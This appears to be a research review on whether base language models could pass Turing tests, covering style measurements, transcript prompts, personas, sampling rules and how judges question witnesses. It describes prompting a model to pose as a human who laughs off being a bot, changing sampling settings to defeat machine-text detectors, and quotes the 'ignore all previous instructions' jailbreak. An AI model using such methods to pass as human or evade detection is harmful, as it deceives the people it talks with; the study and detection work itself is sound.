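
A score of 0.97 does not measure how often a judge would be fooled, or show that Pagan and colleagues' classifiers would fail. MAUVE depends on a program that turns messages into numbers, and these numbers mostly reflect what a message is about. Kang and colleagues themselves advise against using them to tell people from simulations, because they tend to leave out the emotional and cultural signals in how someone writes. Those signals are similar to the clues that gave away the replies on social media.

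Post-trained models also repeated themselves more from one attempt to the next. Kang and colleagues used the Vendi score to estimate how many of the eight replies differed in meaning. On Reddit, the figure was between 6.2 and 6.5 for base models and between 3.3 and 5.1 for post-trained ones. A judge in a live test sees only one reply to each message and couldn't notice this directly, but someone who read hundreds of comments by the same model might.

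### Style and grammar

Milička and colleagues measured style more directly by comparing the models' continuations of 500-word openings with what came next in the original texts. Their benchmark uses 67 grammatical features to place a text on six scales, such as how much it resembles a story or how much persuasive language it contains.

The base version of Llama-3.1-405B did best of the 16 models in English. On average, its continuations differed from the real ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The post-trained version, which later passed Jones and Bergen's three-party test, failed completely on some of the texts. The much older davinci-002 also did well, especially on the scale that measures how far a text relies on words like "here" and "later" instead of spelling things out, where most of the other models failed.

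These results show what a base model can do when given 500 words written by the person it is imitating. A judge's message such as "hi, how's your day going?" gives it much less context.

The advantage also disappeared in Czech. Llama and davinci-002 did not produce usable texts. They repeated fragments or switched to English, and Milička and colleagues concluded that no fully working base model existed for Czech. The best Czech imitation came from Claude 3 Opus, a post-trained model, but it was much further from human style than the best English imitations. A base model of that generation might have had similar trouble in the Finnish Turing test.

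*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) gives a less flattering explanation for one of the base models' human-like scores. People tend to reuse the grammar they have just heard. After "I gave you the book", a speaker is more likely to say "you sent her the letter" than "you sent the letter to her". The study looked for this habit in 707 short English dialogues in which a model had replaced one of the speakers. It covered eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

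The base models reused about 14–17% of the grammatical patterns in the previous message, and the post-trained models reused 19–26%. Four of the base models were not measurably different from people, and the other four reused slightly more. All eight post-trained models reused more than people did.

But the post-trained models' replies also contained more grammatical patterns, which gave them more chances to overlap with the previous message. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of patterns, the order reversed, and base models reused more than their post-trained versions and clearly more than people. The base models' human-like totals therefore seem to come from two differences that cancel out, since their replies were simpler than people's but repeated more of the previous message. A classifier that looked at both features could still tell base models from people. All 16 models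 also stayed closer in meaning to the previous message than people did.

### What the speakers do in a conversation

A message can sound natural but be wrong for the conversation, such as a request for a phone number that the other person has just given. Kang and colleagues tested for this on the MultiWOZ conversations by labelling the purpose of each message, such as giving information, making a request or saying thank you. They compared how often people and models produced each sequence of up to three of these acts, on a scale where 0 means the frequencies are identical.

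For sequences of three acts, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 0.331 and the post-trained version 0.389. The gap for Mistral-Small-24B was smaller, with scores of 0.330 and 0.346. But for Qwen2.5, the post-trained version was closer to people in both sizes. On single acts, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.175 before post-training and 0.119 after. Base models therefore have only a modest advantage here, and some kinds of post-training can reverse it.

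The difference was much clearer in how speakers revealed their preferences. In DialOp, each traveller has a private list of preferences, which people bring up gradually. Kang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to count the preferences in each message. People expressed 0.9 per message on average and base models 0.9–1.2, while post-trained models expressed 2.8–6.6.

In one example, the other speaker opens by asking how the traveller is doing. The person answers, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model writes, "I am doing great. Thanks." The post-trained model writes that it is in town for the day and would like recommendations for somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating.

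Part of the numerical gap comes from the counting method. Post-trained models often copied the exact wording of their list, which made their preferences easier for Gemini to spot than a base model's paraphrases. But the example still shows a problem for a witness with a persona prompt, because a model that treats its character's background as a list of instructions may tell the judge about its hometown, job and hobbies before being asked.

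### A base model with a post-trained supervisor

Kang and colleagues built a "tandem model" to filter out the stray replies that base models sometimes give. A base model writes several candidate messages, and a post-trained model reads the conversation and picks one. The post-trained model must return its choice word for word, so it can't rewrite the message in an assistant's style. In one version, the post-trained model first plans what the speaker would want to do next. In another, it takes the first candidate that meets every requirement on a checklist.

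The main pairing used the base version of Mistral-Small-24B as the writer and post-trained Qwen3-14B as the supervisor. The pairing helped most in the restaurant and sightseeing conversations, where a speaker has to remember a goal. The MAUVE score on MultiWOZ rose from 0.67 for the base model alone to 0.87. The score for sequences of three acts fell from 0.330 to 0.280, which was closer to people's than the score of any single model in the study.

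In casual conversation on Reddit, the base model by itself already had a MAUVE score of 0.97, which left less room for improvement. The tandem scored slightly lower, at 0.93, and its replies were less varied. Results also depended on which model wrote the messages. When the same supervisor picked from messages by the base version of Qwen3-14B, the MultiWOZ score was 0.40, compared with 0.71 for that base model by itself. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that tandem models are the best overall therefore depends on the pairing and the kind of conversation.

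In a Turing test, a tandem could discard a reply that turned into a news article or answered a question nobody had asked. The judge would read only the base model's words, but a post-trained model would have chosen them, so a pass would be partly due to the post-trained model. Writing and comparing several candidates takes time, but this need not give the witness away if the test already delays the machine's messages.

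## Prompting a base model to hold a conversation

All the base models in these comparisons needed a prompt that made a human reply likely to come next. An instruction such as "convince the judge that you are human" would not do this reliably, because a base model might continue it with more instructions ("You have five minutes. Do not use emoji.") or with a blog post about Turing tests.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. Plain requests sometimes work, though. Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3*, a web page of experiments begun in June 2020, advises users to try asking for what they want first. If that fails, they should imagine that a person has already written the text and supply its first few sentences. For a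 conversation, that means the start of a chat log.

### A worked transcript prompt

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to turn a language model into a conversation partner. Software alternates the model's text with the user's, and a prompt hidden from the user sets up a dialogue.

Suppose a judge opens a Turing test with "hi, how's your day going?" The software could call the judge Jo and the model's character Sam, and send the model a document with these parts:

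| Part, in order | Example | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Chat logs from a site that pairs strangers at random. Sam is 27 and works at a garden centre." | The text turns into a short story, an English lesson or a customer-service chat |
| Sample turns | An earlier chat in which Lee asks "u there?" and Sam answers "yeah sorry, was making toast" | Sam's replies are too long or too polished |
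| The judge's message, labelled with Jo's name | "hi, how's your day going?" | The model can't tell who is speaking, and may carry on with Jo's message |
| Sam's name and a colon, with nothing after them | | The model writes a second message from Jo |

The sample turns in the prompt affect the style of the replies most. If Sam's earlier messages are short, in lower case and slightly misspelled, the next one probably will be too. Branwen warns against errors in a GPT-3 prompt because they lead to more errors, but here that would help the model imitate casual typing. Pagan and colleagues also found that examples of a person's writing helped more than a description of it.

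The software then runs a loop:

1. It sends the document to the model, which starts writing after Sam's name. The model might produce "not bad, bit slow at work. you?", followed by Jo's name on a new line and an answer that the judge never gave.
2. When Jo's name appears at the start of a line, the software stops the model, deletes the name and shows the judge only Sam's message.
3. It adds Sam's message to the document. When the judge replies, it adds the reply under Jo's name, writes Sam's name again and goes back to the first step.

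The third step matters because the model has no memory of the chat outside the document. If the software sent only the judge's latest message, Sam might work at a garden centre in one reply and a hospital in the next. The same thing can happen if a chat outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In that case, the software should drop old small talk before it drops the heading.

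People often send two messages in a row, but this simple loop always returns one. A better program would sometimes let the model write Sam's name again and continue. It would also remove speaker labels from the judge's messages. Otherwise a judge could type Sam's name followed by a confession to being a bot, and the model would treat the confession as something Sam had written.

### Lacker's nonsense questions

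A prompt can get a base model to hold a conversation without making it sound convincingly human. Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* describes an informal test from July 2020, when GPT-3 was still a base model. Lacker, a software engineer, used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt. It contained five factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence.

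GPT-3 handled most ordinary questions well. It gave a dog as its favourite animal and explained that dogs are loyal and friendly. But it answered nonsense questions just as confidently, replying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood the questions, it answered that it did. Lacker advised Turing test judges to include some nonsense questions.

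Lacker also warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically, and linked to examples by Branwen and by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. Branwen's prompts got GPT-3 to express uncertainty and to keep track of a sequence of operations. Cammarata addressed the nonsense questions, arguing that the answers depended on the text before the conversation. Every question in Lacker's prompt was sensible and had a straightforward answer, so another straightforward answer was the natural continuation. Cammarata added a description of a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples. GPT-3 had answered Lacker's question about how many bonks are in a quoit with "three", but with the new prompt it answered "yo be real".

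Arram Sabeti, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tried a longer version of this prompt on more questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Some of its mistakes came from the examples in the prompt. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" when both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, and adding two sensible "how" questions fixed this. It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", probably because the prompt included the nonsense question about jumping from Hawaii.

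The improvement would have been less reliable in a normal chat. Sabeti set GPT-3 to pick the most probable token every time. If it had instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, then with Cammarata's prompt it would have begun its answer about quoits with "yo" only about 36% of the time, and with the start of a straight answer 17.5% of the time.

Davis (2022) suspected that such prompts taught GPT-3 to separate common questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis added "I don't know" as a third option. GPT-3 then answered "Yo be real" when asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. By then OpenAI's default GPT-3 was post-trained, so this experiment may not have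 used a base model.

Branwen argues that good output can prove that a model has an ability, but bad output can't prove that it lacks one, because another prompt might work. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from one failed Turing test. Taken to its limit, though, the argument would make it impossible to show that a base model can't pass, since someone could always suggest another prompt.

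Cammarata also knew which questions GPT-3 had got wrong, an advantage that someone writing a prompt for a live Turing test would not have. That prompt has to be ready before the judge types anything, so it can prepare the model for nonsense in general but not for everything a judge might try. Answering every strange question with "yo be real" would also soon make the witness look like a machine.

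### Examples in place of post-training

Lin and colleagues tested how much of post-training a fixed prompt could replace. Their method, URIAL, puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and includes three sample questions and answers. The researchers then used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety, on a scale from 1 to 5.

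The base version of Llama-2-70b scored 3.33 with only a question-and-answer template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the post-trained version's 4.67. URIAL raised the smaller Llama-2-7b's score from 2.90 to 4.33, still below its post-trained version's 4.47.

Lin and colleagues explain this by comparing the models token by token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens in a post-trained model's answers were also the base model's first choice at that point, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" or the "Thank" in "Thank you for reaching out!" The two models differed most near the start of an answer, so a few suitable opening words can lead a base model to answer much like a post-trained one.

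URIAL's sample answers are written in the wrong style for a Turing test. They restate the question warmly, list numbered points and end with a summary, which makes a model recognizable as an assistant. But the results are useful because they show how closely a base model follows its examples. Llama-2-7b scored 3.18 with plainly written sample answers and 4.33 with URIAL, which restyles the answers and adds a description of an assistant. The description may explain some of the rise, but the restyled answers probably account for much of it. Samples of casual human chat might move a base model's style just as far away from an assistant's.

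URIAL was weaker in longer conversations. Lin and colleagues handled these by adding the earlier messages to the prompt, and they gave one successful example. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested this more systematically and found that base models with URIAL scored significantly worse than post-trained models on the second turn of a conversation. The paper suggests that the cause may be the lack of multi-turn examples in the prompt. If so, the sample chat between Lee and Sam should run for several messages and include follow-up questions.

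### A backstory for one speaker

A few sample messages show how Sam types but reveal little about Sam's life. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) adds that information by starting the prompt with a long first-person life story. A base model also writes these stories, by answering open questions such as "Tell me about yourself." The researchers kept the wording simple because academic language tends to produce highly educated speakers. They published about 10,000 stories. In their experience, post-trained models were "completely unsuitable" for the task because they gave short, evasive and vague answers.

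In one published example, the narrator is in their 60s, grew up hungry in the backwoods, and had a mother who couldn't resist spending the family's little money on roses. The story sounds nothing like an assistant, but its details aren't quite consistent. The narrator has always lived in the same neighbourhood, might be considered homeless by some standards, and could spend thousands of dollars more a month. A judge who asked about money or housing could find these contradictions, so such a story is worth checking for consistency before it is used in a Turing test.

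Moon and colleagues wanted the stories to stand in for people in opinion surveys. They asked the model demographic questions in the character of each narrator, repeating each question to estimate the probability of each answer. They then matched stories to real respondents by giving every pairing a score:

w(i, j) = ∏ P(dⱼₗ = tᵢₗ)

Here tᵢₗ is trait l of person i, such as an age group, and dⱼₗ is the same trait for the narrator of story j. The score is the product, over all traits, of the probability that the narrator's trait matches the person's. In the version that usually worked best, each person got the story with the highest score, even if someone else already had it.

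The model then answered six to eight questions from each of three Pew Research Center surveys. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of Llama-3-70B, a base model. This distance reflects how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Survey topic | Better of two short descriptions | Matched backstories | Two random halves of the human sample |
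|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Political typology | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

The backstories reduced the distance by only 3–10%, leaving it three to four times as large as the distance between two groups of people. With another base model, Mixtral-8x22B, the same method did worse than a short biography on two of the three surveys. The paper's abstract gives larger improvements, of up to 18% and 27%, but these figures match a comparison between well-matched and randomly assigned backstories, not one between backstories and other kinds of prompt.

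Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence about conversation. In a live test, a backstory would mainly help the model stay consistent. If the story mentions Sam's hometown, the model can repeat it instead of inventing one.

In the later paper *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a base model answers a series of interview questions and another language model reviews the answers. This produces longer and more consistent stories. An interview is also closer to a Turing test than a monologue is, because the speaker has to respond to someone else's questions. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open platform that generates stories, balances them to match a target population and collects answers to any set of questions.

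### A heading that mentions the Turing test

In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter argued that GPT-4 had failed Turing tests because of its style, not a lack of intelligence. The commenter suggested prompting a base model with a description of "a Turing test conversation where both participants were human" instead of doing complex fine-tuning, and named the newly released Llama 3.1 as the strongest public option.

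Another participant in the discussion thought that no model at the time could fool a motivated judge, and that prompting alone had no chance. Persona-prompted models, including the post-trained Llama 3.1, later passed in short games with ordinary judges, which counts against that view for such games.

The proposed heading could also backfire. Transcripts of Turing tests on the web usually include a machine, so the phrase "Turing test" may make the model more likely to write one of the speakers as a machine. Saying that both participants were human might not fully prevent this, because people seldom mention it unless there is some doubt. Branwen gives an example of a heading strongly affecting the text. When the heading described poetry "reimagined and rewritten by an artificial intelligence", GPT-3 wrote poems, then switched to explaining neural networks and why they would never be truly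 creative.

The chatbot text in recent training data may add to the problem. *BaseChat* (2024) is a public demo that lets people talk to base models through URIAL. Its creator, Lin, noticed that the base version of Llama-3-8B "often thinks it is built by OpenAI", although Meta made it. This shows that a base model can readily describe itself the way a chatbot would. But URIAL's prompt describes an AI assistant, so the finding doesn't show what would happen with a heading about two humans.

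Mentioning the test in the prompt would prepare the model for a suspicious stranger with odd questions. Human witnesses know they are in a test and may joke about being a bot. A prompt could get some of the same benefit without mentioning the test by including a sample chat in which Lee asks whether Sam, the character the model plays, is a bot and Sam laughs it off. A researcher could compare the two approaches cheaply, without human judges, by putting the same 50 questions to a base model with each prompt and counting how often Sam admits to being a machine.

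### Credit for a pass

If a base model passed with a prompt like this, the person who wrote the prompt would deserve some of the credit for choosing Sam's age, job and way of typing. That person may also have tried dozens of versions before finding one that worked.

The same objection applies to the post-trained models that passed with a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen still think it is fair to credit the models. They argue that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI, and that a developer could probably train it to behave the same way without the prompt.

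Without a prompt, a base model isn't in a conversation at all. Extra training could teach it to play a human witness, but it would then no longer be a plain base model. The prompt is written before the judge asks anything, so the model still has to produce every reply to an unexpected question. To estimate how much the model contributes, an experimenter could give the same prompt to a much weaker base model. If judges caught the weaker model easily and the stronger one rarely, the prompt alone could not explain why the stronger model passed.

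## How sampling settings change what judges see

A transcript prompt changes the probabilities that a base model gives to each possible next token. The program running the model then picks one, and depending on its rule for picking, the same model can produce gibberish, endless repetition or something close to human writing.

### The common rules on one example

Suppose a judge asks how Sam's day is going, and the model's probabilities for the next word are 0.50 for "good", 0.30 for "fine", 0.15 for "long" and 0.05 for "soggy". Suppose also that people would choose each word exactly this often.

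Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, which here is "good". Temperature, written T, controls how strongly the program favours probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature (T) of 1 leaves them the same. At T = 0.5, the program squares them, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, then divides each square by their sum, 0.365. This makes rare tokens less common, while temperatures above 1 make them more common.

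Two other rules shorten the list of candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallet set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then scale up the probabilities of the tokens they keep. With p = 0.9, "good" and "fine" add up to only 0.80, so nucleus sampling also keeps "long" and drops "soggy".

| Rule | "good" | "fine" | "long" | "soggy" | Expected uses of "soggy" in 100 choices |
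|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing removed | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 5 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| T = 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation can exclude a rare word such as "soggy", and nobody would notice its absence from a single reply. A long text contains many choices between common and rare words, however, and there is only a 0.6% chance that a person would make 100 such choices without ever picking the rare word. A program that knew which choices to count could therefore recognise truncated text almost every time. A reader may notice nothing, because every word that does appear is one a person might have written.

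### Why the theory needs T = 1

Pretraining brings a model's probabilities closer to people's, but only sampling at T = 1 with no words removed uses those probabilities unchanged. The proof that a perfect model would be undetectable therefore applies only at this setting. In the example, where the model is already perfect, lowering T to 0.5 creates a divergence of 0.13 nats at a single choice. Top-k and nucleus sampling make the divergence infinite because they exclude a word that people sometimes use.

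At T = 1, a real model's mistakes reach the judge. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that the training objective puts recall above precision. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving a very low probability to something people write, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things they wouldn't. A model can therefore have a low loss and still occasionally write nonsense.

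Truncation helps because much of the nonsense is among the least probable tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is one people might use. But such a rule also discards rare tokens that people do use, such as "soggy".

### Loops and gibberish from GPT-2

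Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages, and compared 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each decoding rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if the same phrase appeared at least three times in a row at its end.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
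|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% |
| T = 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% |
| T = 1, nothing removed | 22.7 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating phrases because each repetition made another more probable. People rarely choose the most predictable next word many times in a row, perhaps because they try not to state the obvious.

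Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoided loops but often produced incoherent text. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns to continue, GPT-2 wrote about cattle that say "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute this incoherence to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often. One strange token also makes the following ones harder to predict, which helps explain the text's high perplexity.

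Nucleus sampling came closest to human text on perplexity. It also got the best score, 0.97, on a test in which a classifier tried to separate human from machine text using people's ratings of how typical a passage was and the probability the model gave it. Sampling at T = 1 scored 0.67, and top-k with k = 40 scored 0.19. However, the researchers had to mix 10% of the model's original probabilities back into the truncated ones before scoring. Without this step, both truncation rules scored close to zero, because a program with access to the model, unlike a human judge, could recognise a human text from a single token that the rule would have discarded.

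### Fooling readers and fooling programs

The best evidence that people and programs notice different things comes from Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They also generated text with GPT-2 Large. They trained a BERT classifier for each of three sampling rules, using about 250,000 machine passages and as many human ones. They then showed people 150 human passages and 50 from each rule. Untrained online workers were right only about half the time, so the researchers repeated the study with university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group.

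| Rule | Classifier's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| T = 1, nothing removed | 79% | 71% |

In passages of 192 tokens, top-k text was the hardest for students to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Top-k sampling rarely produced the odd words that people notice, but it overused common ones. At the start of a passage, just 500 distinct tokens made up 80% of top-k text, compared with at least 1,100 for the same share of human text.

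The other two rules fit the pattern less neatly. Students should have found text sampled at T = 1 easiest to spot, but they did slightly better with nucleus sampling. This difference may be chance, since there were only 50 passages per rule, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally difficult. The claim in their title therefore depends mostly on the top-k results.

The classifiers also needed training examples generated with the same sampling setting as the text they judged. One trained on top-k text was right only 44% of the time on text sampled at T = 1, which is worse than guessing. Changing one sampling setting can therefore defeat a detector without making the text more human.

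### Text that is too probable

Even if rare tokens cause most of the visible mistakes, choosing more probable text improves judges' ratings only up to a point. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts by the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, ranging from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. For a 30-token text, the length used in their main experiment, this turning point is about 1.9 nats per token. Above that probability, the model often repeated itself. For example, one highly probable continuation of a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons' 2015 season soon repeated that sentence.

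The main experiment compared 20 combinations of sampling rule and setting, using nearly 10,000 texts and over 38,000 paired ratings. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produced the most varied text and the lowest ratings. The usual rules scored about equally at settings that allowed a lot of variety, but nucleus sampling scored highest at settings that allowed little variety.

A model can get high ratings for quality without passing for human. According to the paper, people make mistakes that a model built only for quality would not imitate. A witness whose every message was sensible and well phrased might get excellent ratings and still seem unlike a student typing in a hurry.

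Repetition seems to have been the main problem with greedy choice in GPT-3. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid trained workers to mark errors in news paragraphs, including some that base GPT-3 wrote at 14 settings. Greedy choice was the worst setting, with more marked errors than the far smaller GPT-2 XL. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the model uses it, made greedy choice the best setting, with about as few marked errors as human text. But a greedy witness would normally give every judge the same answer to the same opening message, which judges could notice only by comparing notes.

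### Larger base models

Sampling at T = 1 still causes problems in long texts, even in today's much larger base models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles and stories for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared a model's average uncertainty about each token of its own text with its loss on human text. The two would be equal if the model imitated human text perfectly. Loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the models' uncertainty about their own text kept rising, about as fast in large models as in small ones.

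Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training. If the program happens to draw something that the language model saw only once in training, the text goes off course from there. The chance of this at each step is proportional to:

m^(1/α − 1)

Here m is the amount of training data, and α measures how quickly words become rarer down a list ordered by frequency. For ordinary prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. More data then hardly helps, because a larger collection always contains new rare words. The measured exponents for prose were about −0.13 in newer model families and about zero in older ones. With an exponent of −0.10, halving the error would take roughly a thousand times as much data.

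This may matter less in a Turing test. A witness in a five-minute game writes only a few short messages, and the judge's replies keep adding human text to the conversation, so errors have less time to build up. Nobody in this study judged whether the text seemed human.

Lowering the temperature made the models less uncertain but worse at predicting human text. Post-training had the same two effects, and the largest post-trained models became too certain. Post-training therefore acts partly like a lower temperature, which may be one reason assistants can write long answers that stay coherent.

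Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested 37 sampling settings on Llama-3.2-3B, apparently the base version because they name the post-trained one separately. With each setting, they generated counterparts to 2,000 human texts. On a measure of vocabulary variety, the human texts scored 95, while the model's texts scored 121 at a temperature of 1, 84 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, and 28 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 1.1, the text became nonsensical and scored 685. Word choice was therefore human-like only in a narrow range of settings.

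The effect on detection programs was even larger. Binoculars, a detector that flags unsurprising text, separated human and machine passages almost perfectly at T = 0.5. At T = 1.1 it ranked nearly all the machine passages as more human than the human ones, although a reader would probably have spotted many of them at once. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports that similar detectors can also reverse their classifications above T = 1.2. But a classifier that Dubois and colleagues trained on text sampled at T = 1 was right 96% of the time at that setting.

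Dubois and colleagues tested a newer base model and found, as Ippolito and colleagues had, that cautious sampling settings made the text easy for a program to detect. They used no human judges, so their results don't show whether the same settings still help the text fool people, as Ippolito and colleagues also found.

### Min-p and other newer rules

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the cut-off in the example is 0.10, which removes only "soggy". If "good" had a probability of 0.95, the cut-off would be 0.19, which would exclude every other word. The rule therefore allows more variety when the top token is less probable.

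Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p and asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B out of 10 for quality. They had 54 valid responses. In the more varied of two conditions, the average scores were:

| Temperature | Min-p | Nucleus | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.02 | 7.67 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 6.83 |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings. They made 12 comparisons between min-p and the older rules on quality and variety, and only one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That one compared quality at T = 3 between min-p and sampling with nothing removed. They also tried the rules on school mathematics problems with base and post-trained versions of nine models. Min-p mostly did no better than the other rules when each had the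 same number of settings to try.

Later work suggests that the choice of truncation rule matters mainly at high temperatures. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 post-trained models and found that most rules performed about the same at T = 1. In one story, nucleus sampling allowed 4 tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2, while min-p allowed 4 and 8. Three of the researchers had also worked on min-p. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that, for models that were robust to temperature changes, no truncation rule beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

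A Turing test doesn't require a temperature (T) of 2, so the newer truncation rules may add little. But correct answers are a poor guide to human-likeness, and Roush and colleagues' findings may not apply to base models. At T = 1, nucleus sampling typically left the post-trained models they tested with only two candidates per token. Base models usually spread probability more widely, so the choice of truncation rule could matter more for them.

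Two programs with identical settings can also produce different text if they apply temperature and truncation in different orders. Most apply temperature first, but the popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default. With T = 2 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, applying temperature first flattens the example's probabilities so much that all four words survive, and "soggy" appears 12% of the time. Truncating first removes "soggy" before temperature can make it more likely. Nguyen and colleagues' first set of ratings was for stories generated with truncation first, which probably helps explain why the truncated stories at T = 3 were still readable.

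### Picking the best of several outputs

A sampling rule applies the same arithmetic to every token, whereas a person who generates several complete replies and sends the best one adds their own judgement to the model's output. Suppose one reply in five contains an obvious giveaway, and the witness sends four replies in a game. Without selection, the judge would see at least one giveaway in 59% of games. If a person who could spot every giveaway chose each reply from five candidates, the figure would fall to about 0.1% without any improvement in the model's writing.

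Liam Porr's blog had the help of a selector, as did the social media replies that a program chose from 20 candidates. The benefit depends on how good the selector is. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried selecting whole texts by the model's own probabilities, discarding extremely probable texts because they tend to repeat. The results were worse than with any of the token-by-token rules. A person, or a second model trained to recognise human writing, adds information that those probabilities don't contain.

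If someone chose which of the model's replies the judge saw, a pass would be partly due to the selector, as with a tandem model. Trying many temperatures on judges and reporting only the most successful one is a milder form of selection. To test the model alone, an experimenter would have to fix the sampling settings in advance and send the judge the first reply the model generates, even if it is a poor one.

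## What gives a base model away

If nobody filters a base model's replies, the judge sees the bad ones as well as the good. The model's mistakes probably differ from the ones judges have learned to look for, because almost everything researchers know about detecting a machine in conversation comes from post-trained models. The evidence on base models comes mainly from people reading finished text.

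### How judges question a witness

Jones and Bergen classified the tactics judges used in their five-minute games, and a game could fall into more than one category. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. They checked whether the witness knew about its situation, such as the weather or the game's interface, in 13%, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

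Judges were most often right in games where they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's prompt. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges. Questions about the weather were among the least useful, as were questions about human experiences such as being in love, which a model's training text includes many descriptions of.

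Judges most often cited style as the reason for their verdict (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Many could only cite a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions (for example, always asking one back) or something the witness didn't know. One judge decided a witness was human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

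### Clues that go out of date

Judges can also keep looking for a habit that newer models have lost. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had 3,824 people each read one short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct explanations of it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half had to pick the human's explanation and half the machine's. Nobody had told the models to sound human.

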